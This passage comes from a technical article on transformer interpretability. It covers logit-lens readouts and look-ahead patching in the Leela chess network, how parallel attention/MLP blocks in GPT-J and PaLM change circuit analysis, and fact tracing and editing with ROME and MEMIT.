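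Leela uses a post-norm layout, which its developers chose because it did better in their own comparisons. An unusual component called Smolgen compresses the whole board into a single vector and uses it to compute an extra term for every attention score. W_QK alone therefore doesn't determine where a head attends, so weight-based scores for Q- and K-composition would miss Smolgen's effect. Smolgen makes no difference to the path expansion when attention patterns are frozen.

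### DeepNorm

Leela also uses DeepNorm, a variant of post-norm that multiplies the residual path by a constant α before each addition:

x′ = LayerNorm(αx + F(x)), with α = (2N)^¼

For N = 15 blocks, α is about 2.34. Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced this formula and a matching initialisation in *DeepNet* (2022) to keep very deep post-norm transformers stable. They trained models with up to 1,000 layers. Their 200-layer translation model, with 3.2 billion parameters, beat a 48-layer model with 12 billion parameters by 5 BLEU points.

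DeepNorm changes the additive picture less than it might seem to. LayerNorm gives the same output if we divide its input by a constant (ignoring the tiny constant under the square root), so

LayerNorm(αx + F(x)) = LayerNorm(x + F(x)/α)

This is ordinary post-norm with every write divided by 2.34. If a write has the same variance as the stream and is uncorrelated with it, the older contents account for half of the total variance afterward in plain post-norm, but 85% under DeepNorm. Early contents can therefore last longer, unless training makes the writes larger to compensate.

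### Why the usual lens does not transfer

In a pre-norm model, an early state and the final state differ only by what the blocks between them add. In Leela, each remaining block also applies two gains to the state. Leela's head was trained on states that had been through all 30 norms, but the state after layer 5 has been through only 12 when the logit lens feeds it to the head.

People often justify the logit lens by iterative inference, the idea that each layer adds a small correction that improves the prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reproduces an argument for this idea, but the argument starts from the update h + F(h), which describes pre-norm and not post-norm layers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) remarks in a footnote that it is unclear whether post-norm networks fit this view.

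### Running the remaining norms without the writes

The pre-norm lens has a second description, which does carry over. Setting all later sublayer outputs to zero and letting the network finish its run gives the same result as skipping those sublayers. To read out Leela's state after layer k, Sandmann and colleagues do this:

1. Run the network normally up to and including layer k.
2. In every later block, set the outputs of attention and MLP to zero.
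3. Keep the later norms, with their gains and the constant α, and recompute each mean and scale from the vector that actually arrives.
4. Set the later norms' biases β to zero.
5. Apply the unchanged output head to the resulting vectors of all 64 squares.

In a pre-norm model, step 2 turns every later update into x + 0, which leaves the stream as it was. The later norms still act on what the silent sublayers read, but nothing comes of it. Only the final norm and the unembedding remain, and these make up the ordinary lens. (Standard implementations keep the final norm's β, so the match is exact only if step 4 spares that one.)

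In post-norm, each silent sublayer still applies its norm:

x′ = ΓC(αx) / σ(αx) = ΓCx / σ(x)

Multiplying x by α also multiplies its standard deviation by α, so α cancels in the normalization. The first version of the paper presented keeping α as essential, but the revision notes that it has no numerical effect here.

Most of the recomputed scales also cancel, because each one divides the whole vector by a number and the next norm removes any overall factor. With the biases gone, applying the remaining norms is equivalent to multiplying by one fixed matrix, the product of their gains and centring steps, and dividing once at the end.

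For example, suppose the state is (1, 1, −1, −1) with one block to go, and both of that block's norms have the gain (2, 1, 1, 2). The first norm gives (2, 1, −1, −2). The second divides this by its scale, 1.58, and applies the gain again, which gives (2.53, 0.63, −0.63, −2.53). The first entry is four times the second, although they started out equal. A lens that skipped these norms would give the head the wrong proportions. If all gains were one, the lens could skip the norms, because they would leave an already normalised state unchanged.

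Sandmann and colleagues justify the method with the sum that Mickus and colleagues derived for BERT, modified to include the powers of α. The lens keeps only the terms from the input and from layers up to k. Unlike deleting an early write, this leaves the retained terms in the same proportions as in the full run, because they all pass through the same remaining norms.

### Playing strength by layer

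Meaningless readouts would play bad chess at every depth, so Sandmann and colleagues tested them in a tournament. The players were the readouts from the input and all 15 layers, plus an external copy of Leela's network with a known rating as an anchor. Each pair played from 200 openings, once with each colour, and each player always chose its most probable move. The researchers also ran the readouts as bots on the chess site Lichess.

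| Readout | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 | 906 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 1,205 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 1,482 |
| Full network | 2,268 | 2,099 |

Tournament strength rises at every layer. It improves quickly at first, then by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, and then by 1,151 over the last three layers. The Lichess ratings follow the same overall pattern but are less reliable, since the bots could play only against other bots and few of those were weak enough to suit the early layers.

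The results on puzzles were similar. In the 2025 version's test of 10,000 puzzles of varying difficulty, early and middle layers solved some of the easy ones, and the last layers brought the largest gains on the hard ones.

Dropping the norm biases in step 4 is the most debatable choice, because they could equally count as part of the norm. Keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

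The results are good evidence that the lens recovers real information from a state, but they don't show that it recovers all of it. The full network is almost 600 Elo points stronger than the layer 13 readout, so by the standard Elo formula it would score about 97% against that readout. The last block may compute a lot, or the head may rely on something the last block normally adds, such as a roughly constant offset. BERT's head, for example, could make little use of the feed-forward term without the bias term. Zeroing Leela's later sublayers also removes their constant parts, so an early layer's Elo may understate how much the network has computed by that point.

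### Forgotten puzzles

The network often ranks the right move first at an intermediate layer but ranks another move above it in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles. In one, the winning move is a rook sacrifice, which the lens gives a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13. The final output gives it 12% and puts a safer rook move first with 40%. The chess engine Stockfish rates the sacrifice as winning and the safer move as roughly equal.

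Sandmann and colleagues attribute such reversals to a preference for safe moves that takes over in the late layers. They also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks with different widths and depths. Keeping the norm biases left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly unchanged.

Some of these cases are probably luck. If the 15 readouts before the final output keep switching between moves, some will occasionally favor the right one. Luck can't easily explain a move that stays above 60% for ten layers, as this sacrifice does.

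A trained lens might have missed the effect. The tuned lens, for instance, fits an affine map for each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output. It is meant to correct for differences between the coordinates of early and late states. The ordinary lens does have such problems. In the pre-norm models BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, it gives very high probability to the input token at many layers.

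But in a forgotten puzzle, the disagreement between the lens and the final output is the result of interest. Training would penalise a lens for producing 88% where the network's final output is 12%. If the late layers shift most positions towards safe moves, the fitted map could learn that average shift and apply it to layer 10, before the network has made it. The zero-ablation lens has no trained parameters, so it can't learn this shift. It also has no way to correct for an early state that uses different coordinates from the ones the head was trained on, so some of its disagreements could be misreadings.

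The first version of the paper suggested that the ordinary lens's biased outputs might come from keeping the final norm's β. This could explain a constant preference for certain tokens, but not a preference for whichever token is the input, because β adds the same amounts to the logits in every context.

### One architecture and a nonlinear head

Sandmann and colleagues measured how well the ranking of moves read out at each layer of Leela agreed with the final ranking. The correlation was negative in the first layers, stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. In GPT-2, the same measure for tokens rose almost linearly with depth.

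This could be due to the difference between chess and language or between post-norm and pre-norm. Post-norm gives late writes more weight, and Leela's last MLP produces a much larger output than the earlier ones. Normalizing after a large last write would shrink everything already in the stream and could easily change how the moves are ranked. A pre-norm Leela would help separate the two explanations, but none exists.

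The output head limits what one can do with the sum behind the lens. It first passes each square's vector through a layer with a nonlinear activation function called Mish. Two matrices then turn the result into a "source" vector and a "target" vector for that square. The logit for a move from square a to square b is the dot product of a's source vector and b's target vector. (Pawn promotions need some extra steps.)

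Direct logit attribution therefore fails here for two reasons. First, Mish acts on the sum of all terms, as GELU does in BERT's head. Second, even with Mish frozen at its values from the run, each logit would be a product of two sums. Each sum would have 32 terms (the input, 30 writes and a bias), so the logit would split into 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, most of which would involve two different components. The lens avoids this problem because it gives the head one complete vector per square and doesn't measure how much each write contributed.

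Because the head includes a Mish nonlinearity, a wrong overall length can change the order of the moves as well as how confident the readout is. With a linear head, it would change only the confidence. The head also has its own biases, which the lens leaves in place.

### Patching needs no sum

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had already studied the same network without decomposing anything. They used a copy fine-tuned to see only the current position, and about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network does not. They say in an appendix that norms on the residual stream make some interpretability techniques harder to apply, but did not hinder their experiments.

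They mainly used activation patching. For each puzzle they made a corrupted board, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the stream at one square and one layer with its value from the corrupted run, and let the network continue. Every later norm computes its scale from the patched stream, so the method doesn't require freezing scales or tracking gains, and it would work the same way on GPT-2.

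Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that Leela considers future moves. They found that the target square of the third move (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply) matters far more than expected. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the ordinary squares averaged 0.55.

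Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, often carries this information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5. The head is at the depth where the readouts begin to improve sharply, which suggests that the jump in Elo comes from the network and not just from the lens.

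Patching also provides a check on forgotten puzzles that doesn't depend on the lens. Sandmann and colleagues patched the third move's target square in 5,597 of these puzzles and measured the effect on the network's real output. In 85.9% of them, this reduced the log odds of the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. The network had apparently looked ahead in most of these puzzles, even though it chose a different move.

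A decomposition describes a single run, so it doesn't reliably show what would happen without a given write. Patching directly measures the effect of a change, including the new scales and every later sublayer's response, but it needs a second input, and the result depends on which input is used. It also can't show which move an intermediate state favours. The lens falls between decomposition and patching because it switches off all the later sublayers, which creates a kind of run that didn't occur in training.

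Patching or ablating one component at a time can also miss components that back each other up. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued the work on the fine-tuned network, and Sandmann and colleagues tested four more look-ahead heads that it had identified. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the key connection in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also cutting the matching connection in L13H3 raised this to 44.4%. Cutting the strongest other connection in each head instead displaced it in only 7.5%.

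## GPT-J and PaLM: the paths that parallel blocks remove

GPT-2, BERT and Leela all run attention first and then give the result to the MLP. A parallel block feeds the same vector to both modules and adds both outputs to the stream:

x′ = x + Attn(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x))

The stream remains a plain sum, as in GPT-2, but a block's MLP no longer receives what the same block's attention has written.

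### Less traffic between chips

The parallel layout comes from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. In the 2021 release post, Komatsuzaki lists it as a minor change "for decreased communication". When a model is too big for one chip, engineers divide each weight matrix among several. Each chip holds only part of a module's output, and the chips must exchange and add their parts (an all-reduce) before the next module can start. A sequential block needs one all-reduce after attention and another after the MLP. In a parallel block, each chip first adds its parts of the two outputs, so a single all-reduce is enough to sum the results across chips.

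*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the parallel layout raised throughput by 15% in GPT-J's code base and left the loss curves about the same early in training. The 20-billion-parameter model it describes uses the same layout. In Komatsuzaki's post, GPT-J trains on slightly more tokens per second than GPT-Neo, a model less than half its size. However, GPT-J also had larger attention heads and a different software stack, so we can't attribute all of that speed to the parallel blocks.

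Google then used parallel blocks in PaLM, its 2022 family of models with up to 540 billion parameters. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why parallel blocks make PaLM faster to run. Each block has one norm instead of two. Some of the attention and MLP matrices can be merged into larger ones, which chips multiply more efficiently. Most importantly, each block needs one all-reduce instead of two. A sequential variant of the largest PaLM took 14% longer per generation step on 64 chips. The gap was smaller while the model processed a prompt, because the chips then divide the work so that they exchange less activation data.

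The layout is still in use. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its models, describes the model's parallel blocks as equivalent in performance to sequential ones, with much better throughput. The two kinds of model may still compute their answers differently, because some routes through a sequential network have no counterpart in a parallel one.

### The final state is still a sum

With a_l for the attention write of block l and m_l for its MLP write, the final state after L blocks is

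x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

*GPT-J-6B* (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021) has 28 blocks with 16 heads each. Its final state is the sum of 57 terms, which are the embedding and the attention and MLP writes from each block. Direct logit attribution works as in GPT-2, with the final norm's scale frozen in the same way. The logit lens also works, since the state after any block is still the final state minus the later writes.

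Merged matrices can obscure the separate attention and MLP terms. *BAM! Just Like That* (2024) describes the output of a parallel block as a single projection of the concatenated attention and MLP outputs, plus the residual. Splitting the projection matrix into two slices is enough to attribute a logit to attention and the MLP separately, as with the heads of an attention module.

### In a single block, the MLP receives no context

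To see what goes missing, take a model with one block and follow the input to a single MLP neuron. Let w be the neuron's input weights, with the gain and centring folded in, and let σ_i be the scale of the embedding at position i. In a sequential block, the MLP's norm acts on the stream after attention, whose scale we can call σ′_i. The neuron's input is

sequential: (1/σ′_i) (w W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j (A^h_ij / σ_j) w W_OV^h W_E t_j) + constant

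parallel: (1/σ_i) w W_E t_i + constant

The sequential input has a term for every head, and each of these contains information from other positions. In the parallel block, only the embedding of the present token remains. (This assumes that the model does not add position vectors to the stream. GPT-J doesn't. It uses rotary embeddings, which supply position information inside attention.)

The MLP's write is therefore a fixed function m(t) of the present token, and the logits of the one-block parallel model are

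logits at i = (1/σ_f) (W_U (W_E t_i + m(t_i)) + Σ_h Σ_j (A^h_ij / σ_j) W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j) + constant

A one-layer model with parallel blocks is effectively an attention-only model with a better direct path. The MLP can improve predictions of which token tends to follow the current one, but it cannot process the attention heads' output.

Suppose one head writes 1 along some direction if token A has occurred earlier, and another head writes 1 along a second direction if token B has. Ignoring the norm, a ReLU neuron in a sequential block can add the two signals and subtract 1, so that it is active only if both tokens have occurred. In a parallel block, the neuron receives neither signal, and the two heads' contributions to the logits add up. The model needs a second block to respond to the combination.

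This restriction also makes part of the network easier to analyse. In a deeper parallel model without position vectors, the first block's MLP still depends only on the present token, so one can compute x_0 + m_1 for every token in the vocabulary and use the resulting table as the embedding. Path expansion, which normally stops at an MLP, can then include the first MLP exactly, because a table lookup is linear in t_i. In GPT-2, such a table would be only an approximation, because the first MLP also depends on the first attention module's output.

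### Counting the routes

At the level of sublayers, a route through a sequential block can skip both modules, go through attention only, go through the MLP only, or go through attention and then the MLP. These four options per block give 4^L routes through L blocks. A parallel block lacks the last option, so there are 3^L routes. The table compares GPT-J with a sequential model of the same depth.

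| | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Routes through one sublayer | 56 | 56 |
| Routes through two sublayers | 1,540 | 1,512 |
| Routes through three sublayers | 27,720 | 26,208 |
| Sublayers on the longest route | 56 | 28 |
| Routes that avoid every MLP | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁸ |

The parallel model keeps only about one route in 3,150, but it keeps nearly all of the short ones. Among routes through two sublayers, it lacks just 28, one for each block. Most of the missing routes are long, and no route through more than 28 sublayers remains. The count doesn't measure how much each route contributes, so the missing 99.97% could matter a great deal or very little.

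Most of these routes pass through an MLP, so they show which modules can feed which but aren't terms in a linear expansion. With attention patterns and scales frozen, only routes that avoid the MLPs contribute separate linear terms to the logits, and both layouts have the same number of these routes (last row). Every route that the parallel layout removes includes a step from a block's attention into the same block's MLP.

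A parallel layout removes one term from the expansion of each MLP's input. In a sequential model, the input to block l's MLP is the sum of the embedding, l attention outputs and l − 1 earlier MLP outputs, which makes 2l terms. In a parallel model, the sum leaves out the attention output from block l, so it has 2l − 1 terms. The first block's MLP has one input term instead of two, and the MLP in GPT-J's last block has 55 instead of 56.

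### Composition between heads, and through MLPs

Parallel blocks keep every direct path from one attention head to another. Heads in the same block can't feed each other in either the sequential or the parallel layout, because they all read the same input. A head can still feed the queries, keys or values of a head in a later block, so a previous-token head in one block and an induction head in the next would work as they do in GPT-2. The composition scores for pairs of heads also keep their pre-norm form, with only the later head's normalization gain between the two matrices.

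In a sequential model, a chain from a head through an MLP to another head needs two blocks, because the MLP can read the first head's output in the same block. In a parallel model it needs three, because the MLP can't read that output until the next block, and the second head can't read the MLP's output until the block after that. The step from an MLP to a later head takes one block in both layouts. A computation that alternates between moving information across positions and transforming it can therefore have at most 28 steps in GPT-J, instead of 56. For the largest PaLM, which has 118 blocks, the limit is 118 instead of 236.

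Researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, often draw the network as a graph. Its nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the logits, and an edge connects each write to each later read. If a head's queries, keys and values count as three separate reads, a sequential model with GPT-J's dimensions has 317,171 edges and GPT-J has 316,723. The 448 edges that GPT-J lacks, only 0.14% of the total, would connect the 16 heads in each of the 28 blocks to that block's MLP. Removing them eliminates almost all of the sublayer routes because a long route through a sequential network very likely uses at least one.

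A circuit-finding program written for sequential models could mistakenly include these 448 edges. If it tests an edge by subtracting a head's output from what it treats as the MLP's input, it can measure a sizeable effect for a connection that GPT-J doesn't have.

Parallel blocks make ablations slightly simpler. If we delete a head in a sequential block, the block's MLP receives a different input and may write something different. In a parallel block, the MLP's write and normalisation scale depend only on the block's input, so neither changes. The stream after the block therefore changes by exactly the head's write, and we don't have to freeze anything. If the head is in the last block, no MLP can compensate for its removal, although the scale of the final norm can still change.

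### The state between attention and MLP

In a sequential block, the residual stream has a halfway point after attention and before the MLP. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines a language model's layers by the sequential formula, gives this halfway state its own symbol and includes it in its table of things to interpret. Software is often written for sequential blocks too. TransformerLens' source code page, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, lists `resid_pre`, `resid_mid` and `resid_post` as the stream vectors before, in the middle of and after a block.

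In a parallel block, one can still calculate x + a, the block's input plus the attention write, but no module takes it as input. One could equally calculate x + m, the block's input plus the MLP write, since neither module comes first. GPT-J therefore has 29 stream states at each position (the embedding and one after every block), whereas a sequential model of the same depth has 57.

In a parallel block, a logit lens or a probe applied to x + a still measures what is in that vector, and comparing the result with the one for x shows what attention has added, but neither shows what information the MLP had available. The best structural-probe score on GPT-2's raw stream came from one of these halfway states, so we can conclude that the next MLP had access to the grammatical structure found there. In GPT-J, the same result would show only that the next block had access to it.

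The parallel layout has a larger effect on patching. In GPT-2, replacing the halfway state also changes the MLP's input, but GPT-J has no single equivalent intervention. Replacing the attention output changes the stream after the block but does not affect that block's MLP, whereas replacing the block's input changes both modules. To change only the MLP's input, one has to patch the copy of the stream that goes into the MLP.

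### One norm or two

GPT-J uses one norm per block and gives its output to both modules. Black and colleagues meant to do the same in GPT-NeoX-20B, but an oversight in their code gave each module its own norm:

x′ = x + Attn(Norm₁(x)) + MLP(Norm₂(x))

They noticed too late to restart the training run. Later small-scale experiments showed no difference in performance. Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained for studies of this kind, also has two norms per block.

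The algebra suggests why the mistake did no harm. Both norms act on the same vector x, so they subtract the same mean and divide by the same scale. With z for the result of these two steps,

Norm₁(x) = γ₁ ⊙ z + β₁

Norm₂(x) = γ₂ ⊙ z + β₂

The two norms differ only in their gains and biases, which can be folded into the weights and biases of the modules that read them. After folding, a block with two norms is equivalent to a block with one norm that has no gain or bias. The second norm therefore gives the model almost nothing that it couldn't learn in the neighbouring weights. An exception is an input projection without a bias, which cannot absorb the norm's bias β. Training could still go differently, since the optimiser adjusts gains and matrices separately.

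GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 blocks and 89 norms, but only 45 different scales at each position, one for each block and one for the final norm. In any parallel block, with one norm or two, an earlier write reaches the queries and the MLP neurons at the same position divided by the same scale. We can therefore compare how strongly a head and a neuron respond to that write without knowing the scale. In GPT-2 we would need the scales of both norms, because the input to the MLP's norm also includes what attention has just written.

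With two norms, however, such comparisons require the folded weights. Suppose a query and a neuron both have the raw input weights (1, 1), but their norms have the gains (2, 1) and (1, 2). The query then reads the direction (2, 1) and the neuron reads (1, 2), so their cosine is 0.8 instead of 1. With GPT-J's shared norm, equal raw weights always mean equal directions. The gain still affects the angle between unequal weights, so it is best to fold it in for GPT-J too. The same folding would let engineers merge the input matrices of a model with two norms, as PaLM does with one norm.

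### How much the two layouts differ

Now give a sequential and a parallel block the same weights and the same input x. Let a be the attention write, which is identical in both, and let M stand for the MLP together with its norm. The two outputs differ by

M(x + a) − M(x) ≈ J a

where J is the matrix of derivatives of M at x. The approximation holds when a is small enough for M to be nearly linear between x and x + a. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, prove a version in which both modules' outputs have a common factor τ. The difference is then τ² times the derivative applied to the attention output, plus terms of order τ³. Halving both outputs therefore cuts the difference to about a quarter.

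If a network has L blocks and each write is proportional to 1/L, the two layouts differ by order 1/L² per block and by about 1/L over the whole network. They would therefore be nearly equivalent in a very deep network with very small writes. In real networks, writes don't shrink this neatly with depth, so the difference has to be measured.

The norm inside M makes some attention writes matter less than others. The derivative of RMSNorm without a gain is

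(1/RMS(x)) (I − x xᵀ/|x|²)

The first factor means that a write changes the MLP's input less when the stream is already large. The second removes the part of a that points along x. If a is one tenth as long as x and at right angles to it, the MLP's input turns by about 6 degrees. The input doesn't change if a points in the same direction as x, however long a is. The difference then depends on whether the MLP's neurons respond to the changed direction.

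*Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers Using Parallel Attention* (2023) assumes that attention's output is short compared with its input, and uses this to explain why parallel blocks perform well. (Its formula puts a norm after the addition, so its models are post-norm.) The paper also treats the success of parallel blocks as support for the assumption, which is a weak inference. A short attention output explains why one can convert a trained sequential block to a parallel one without much damage, but a model trained with parallel blocks from the start can adapt to them, for example by leaving the next block's MLP to process attention's output.

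Mudarisov and colleagues tested such conversions. For each block of a trained sequential model, they measured how much the MLP's output changes, relative to the output's size, when the MLP reads x instead of x + a. They then made blocks parallel in order of this score and measured the loss on OpenWebText.

| Model | Blocks made parallel | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 18 with low scores | 0.02 |
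| GPT-2 Large | 4 with high scores | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 with low scores | 0.009 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 with high scores | 0.71 |

Half of GPT-2 Large's 36 blocks hardly use the path from their attention to their own MLP, but in a few others it is essential. For Mistral, an increase of 0.71 in loss means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens falls by about half. The first-order formula is therefore unreliable for a whole model unless one checks it block by block. Mudarisov and colleagues estimate that converting the 18 blocks to the parallel layout would make GPT-2 Large 1.24 times as fast, but they calculated this from the modules' running times and did not build an optimised version.

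In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) cut the connection from attention to the MLP in every block of GPT-2 at once, making the whole model parallel. Quality fell significantly, though much less than when they removed attention altogether. They had expected the connection to be dispensable because the MLPs' inputs change little from one block to the next, even though the attention outputs vary a lot. But similar inputs can produce different outputs if the neurons respond to the small part that changes.

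They also found that removing the first attention module raised GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) much more than removing any later one. One possible reason, based on the formula for a single block, is that the first MLP loses its only source of context, while later MLPs can still read what attention wrote in all earlier blocks.

Kim and colleagues' remedy keeps the speed of parallel blocks but gives every MLP the output of the first attention module as an extra input:

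x′ = x + Attn(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x) + Norm(a_1))

Models trained this way reached a lower perplexity than the standard GPT design. The extra input restores a missing connection from attention to the MLP only in the first block. From the second block on, it adds no new route, because a_1 is already part of the stream, but it gives a_1 its own norm, so later writes can't make a_1 small by comparison.

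## GPT-J and Pythia: experiments on models with parallel blocks

Many findings about how language models work come from GPT-2, whose MLPs receive the output of attention in the same block. If a finding depends on that connection, it should disappear or change in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia, where attention's output reaches MLPs only in later blocks. Researchers have experimented on both layouts by tracing how models recall facts and by deleting or reordering whole blocks.

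### Recalling a fact in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and save all its states.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle") and run the model again. It now usually gets the answer wrong.
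3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one saved state back at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The gain in the probability of "Seattle" from step 2 to step 3 measures how much that state matters.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring a single module had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten successive MLPs or attention modules at a time. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLPs around layer 17 recovered 6.6 points, while restoring attention modules recovered at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

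Meng and colleagues then repeated step 3 while holding every MLP output at the last subject token at its value from the noisy run. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs instead made no such difference. They conclude that MLPs in the middle layers read the subject's name and add facts about it to the stream, and that attention in later layers copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

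### "MLP after attention" in GPT-J

For GPT-2, this account doesn't specify which attention modules supply the name. The last piece of the name could arrive in the same block as the MLP that uses it. (A footnote in the paper puts attention after the MLP, but its equation has the right order for GPT-2.) In GPT-J, "MLP after attention" can only mean an MLP after the attention modules of earlier blocks.

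Meng and colleagues ran the same traces on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, leaving out prompts for which the larger model predicted a different answer. The pattern was similar. In both models, states at the last subject token were important and MLPs played a large role there, while attention again dominated at the end of the prompt. Recall of this kind therefore doesn't need a connection from attention to the MLP in the same block.

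The traces for GPT-J and GPT-2 measure slightly different things. Suppose we restore the clean state at the last subject token after block l. In GPT-J, the next MLP reads only this state, so its output there is the same as in the normal run. In GPT-2, the next MLP also reads what attention has just added from the subject's other tokens, which still contain noise. Effects of equal size in the two models could therefore come from repairing slightly different amounts of computation.

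Attention in the first layers had a more visible effect at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that a shallower model has to gather the subject's name in a layer or two. The second explanation fits GPT-J, which has 28 blocks, better than GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44, only four fewer than GPT-2 XL.

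The parallel layout is another possible reason, because attention has to finish gathering the name one block earlier for the same MLPs to use it. But that shift is small, and restoring ten layers at a time would blur it.

### Which block writes and which block reads

In a follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at GPT-J and wrote their equations for parallel blocks. They compared the effect of restoring each state at the last subject token with and without the MLPs held at their noisy values. The difference was large in the early layers and shrank after layer 8. They chose the MLPs of layers 3 to 8 as the ones that matter for recall.

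Layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J come earlier than the peak in GPT-2 XL, even relative to depth. They lie between 11% and 29% of the way through the model, while the GPT-2 XL peak, at layer 17, is 35% of the way through. The comparison is rough because the GPT-J range is based on a gap, while the GPT-2 XL figure is the highest point of a curve. An early position is also not unique to parallel blocks. In a replication on Gemma 2 2B, whose 26 blocks are sequential, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) selected layers 3 to 10 because they had the largest gap between the effects of disabling MLPs and disabling attention.

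With these layers we can trace a fact through GPT-J, using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Attention at "Jordan" first has to bring in "Michael", since "Jordan" alone could mean a country. The MLPs at "Jordan" then add "basketball" to the stream, and attention at "of" copies it from there. The table, which numbers the blocks from 0, shows how soon the next step can use each write.

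| Write | Next step | Earliest block in GPT-J | Earliest block in a sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael", by attention in block 2 | MLP at "Jordan" | 3 | 2 |
| "Basketball", by the MLP in block 8 | Attention at "of" | 9 | 9 |
| "Basketball", by attention in block 9 | MLP at "of" | 10 | 9 |

The first important MLP, in block 3, can use only what attention wrote in blocks 0 to 2, and the one in block 8 can use what attention wrote in blocks 0 to 7. GPT-J has enough blocks for the whole chain, so the one-block delay at two of the steps has little effect here.

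This route is only an outline of a circuit. Causal tracing shows that MLPs in a range of layers matter at a certain token, but Meng and colleagues did not identify the heads that gather the name or copy the answer, or test the connections between particular modules. The evidence for the first step in GPT-J is mainly the strong effect of early attention. To test the delay directly, one could replace the attention output of a single block at "Jordan" and record the MLP writes. The first MLP to respond must be in the next block in GPT-J, but can be in the same block in GPT-2. The size of the same-block response would show whether GPT-2 uses this shorter route.

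### Editing the fact

If the MLPs hold the fact, changing their weights should change it. Meng and colleagues' first editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one MLP, treating its output matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts. ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model predict the new fact, then makes a small change to W so that Wk equals v, while changing W's outputs for other keys as little as possible.

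The key depends on the attention output of the same block in GPT-2 but not in GPT-J. Code that recomputes the key from GPT-2's formula would therefore get the wrong vector for GPT-J, but recording the neurons' activations during a run works for both models. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J.

| Percentage of cases in which the edited model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
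|---|---|---|
| prefers the new fact to the old one | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| does so when the prompt has a different wording | 96.4 | 99.1 |
| keeps the right answer for related subjects | 75.4 | 78.9 |

ROME works about equally well in both models. This is unsurprising because an edit relies mainly on the path from an MLP to later attention, which both layouts have. The result still confirms that GPT-J's MLPs receive enough information about the subject from earlier blocks to give each subject its own key.

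MEMIT, the method from the follow-up, edits thousands of facts at once by spreading each change over layers 3 to 8. Because the stream is a sum, several MLPs can each add part of a desired change. MEMIT first finds a target state after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to add one sixth of the difference between the current state and this target, layer 4 to add one fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 adds the rest.

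The method runs the model again after each edit, because changing one layer changes the inputs to later layers. In GPT-J, an edited MLP affects the next block's MLP only directly, whereas in a sequential model it also does so through the attention module between them.

After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the desired answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model scored only 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on unrelated facts. So treating the residual stream as a plain sum is a good guide to where one can add information, at least when the method keeps checking the result by running the model.

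### Deleting and swapping blocks

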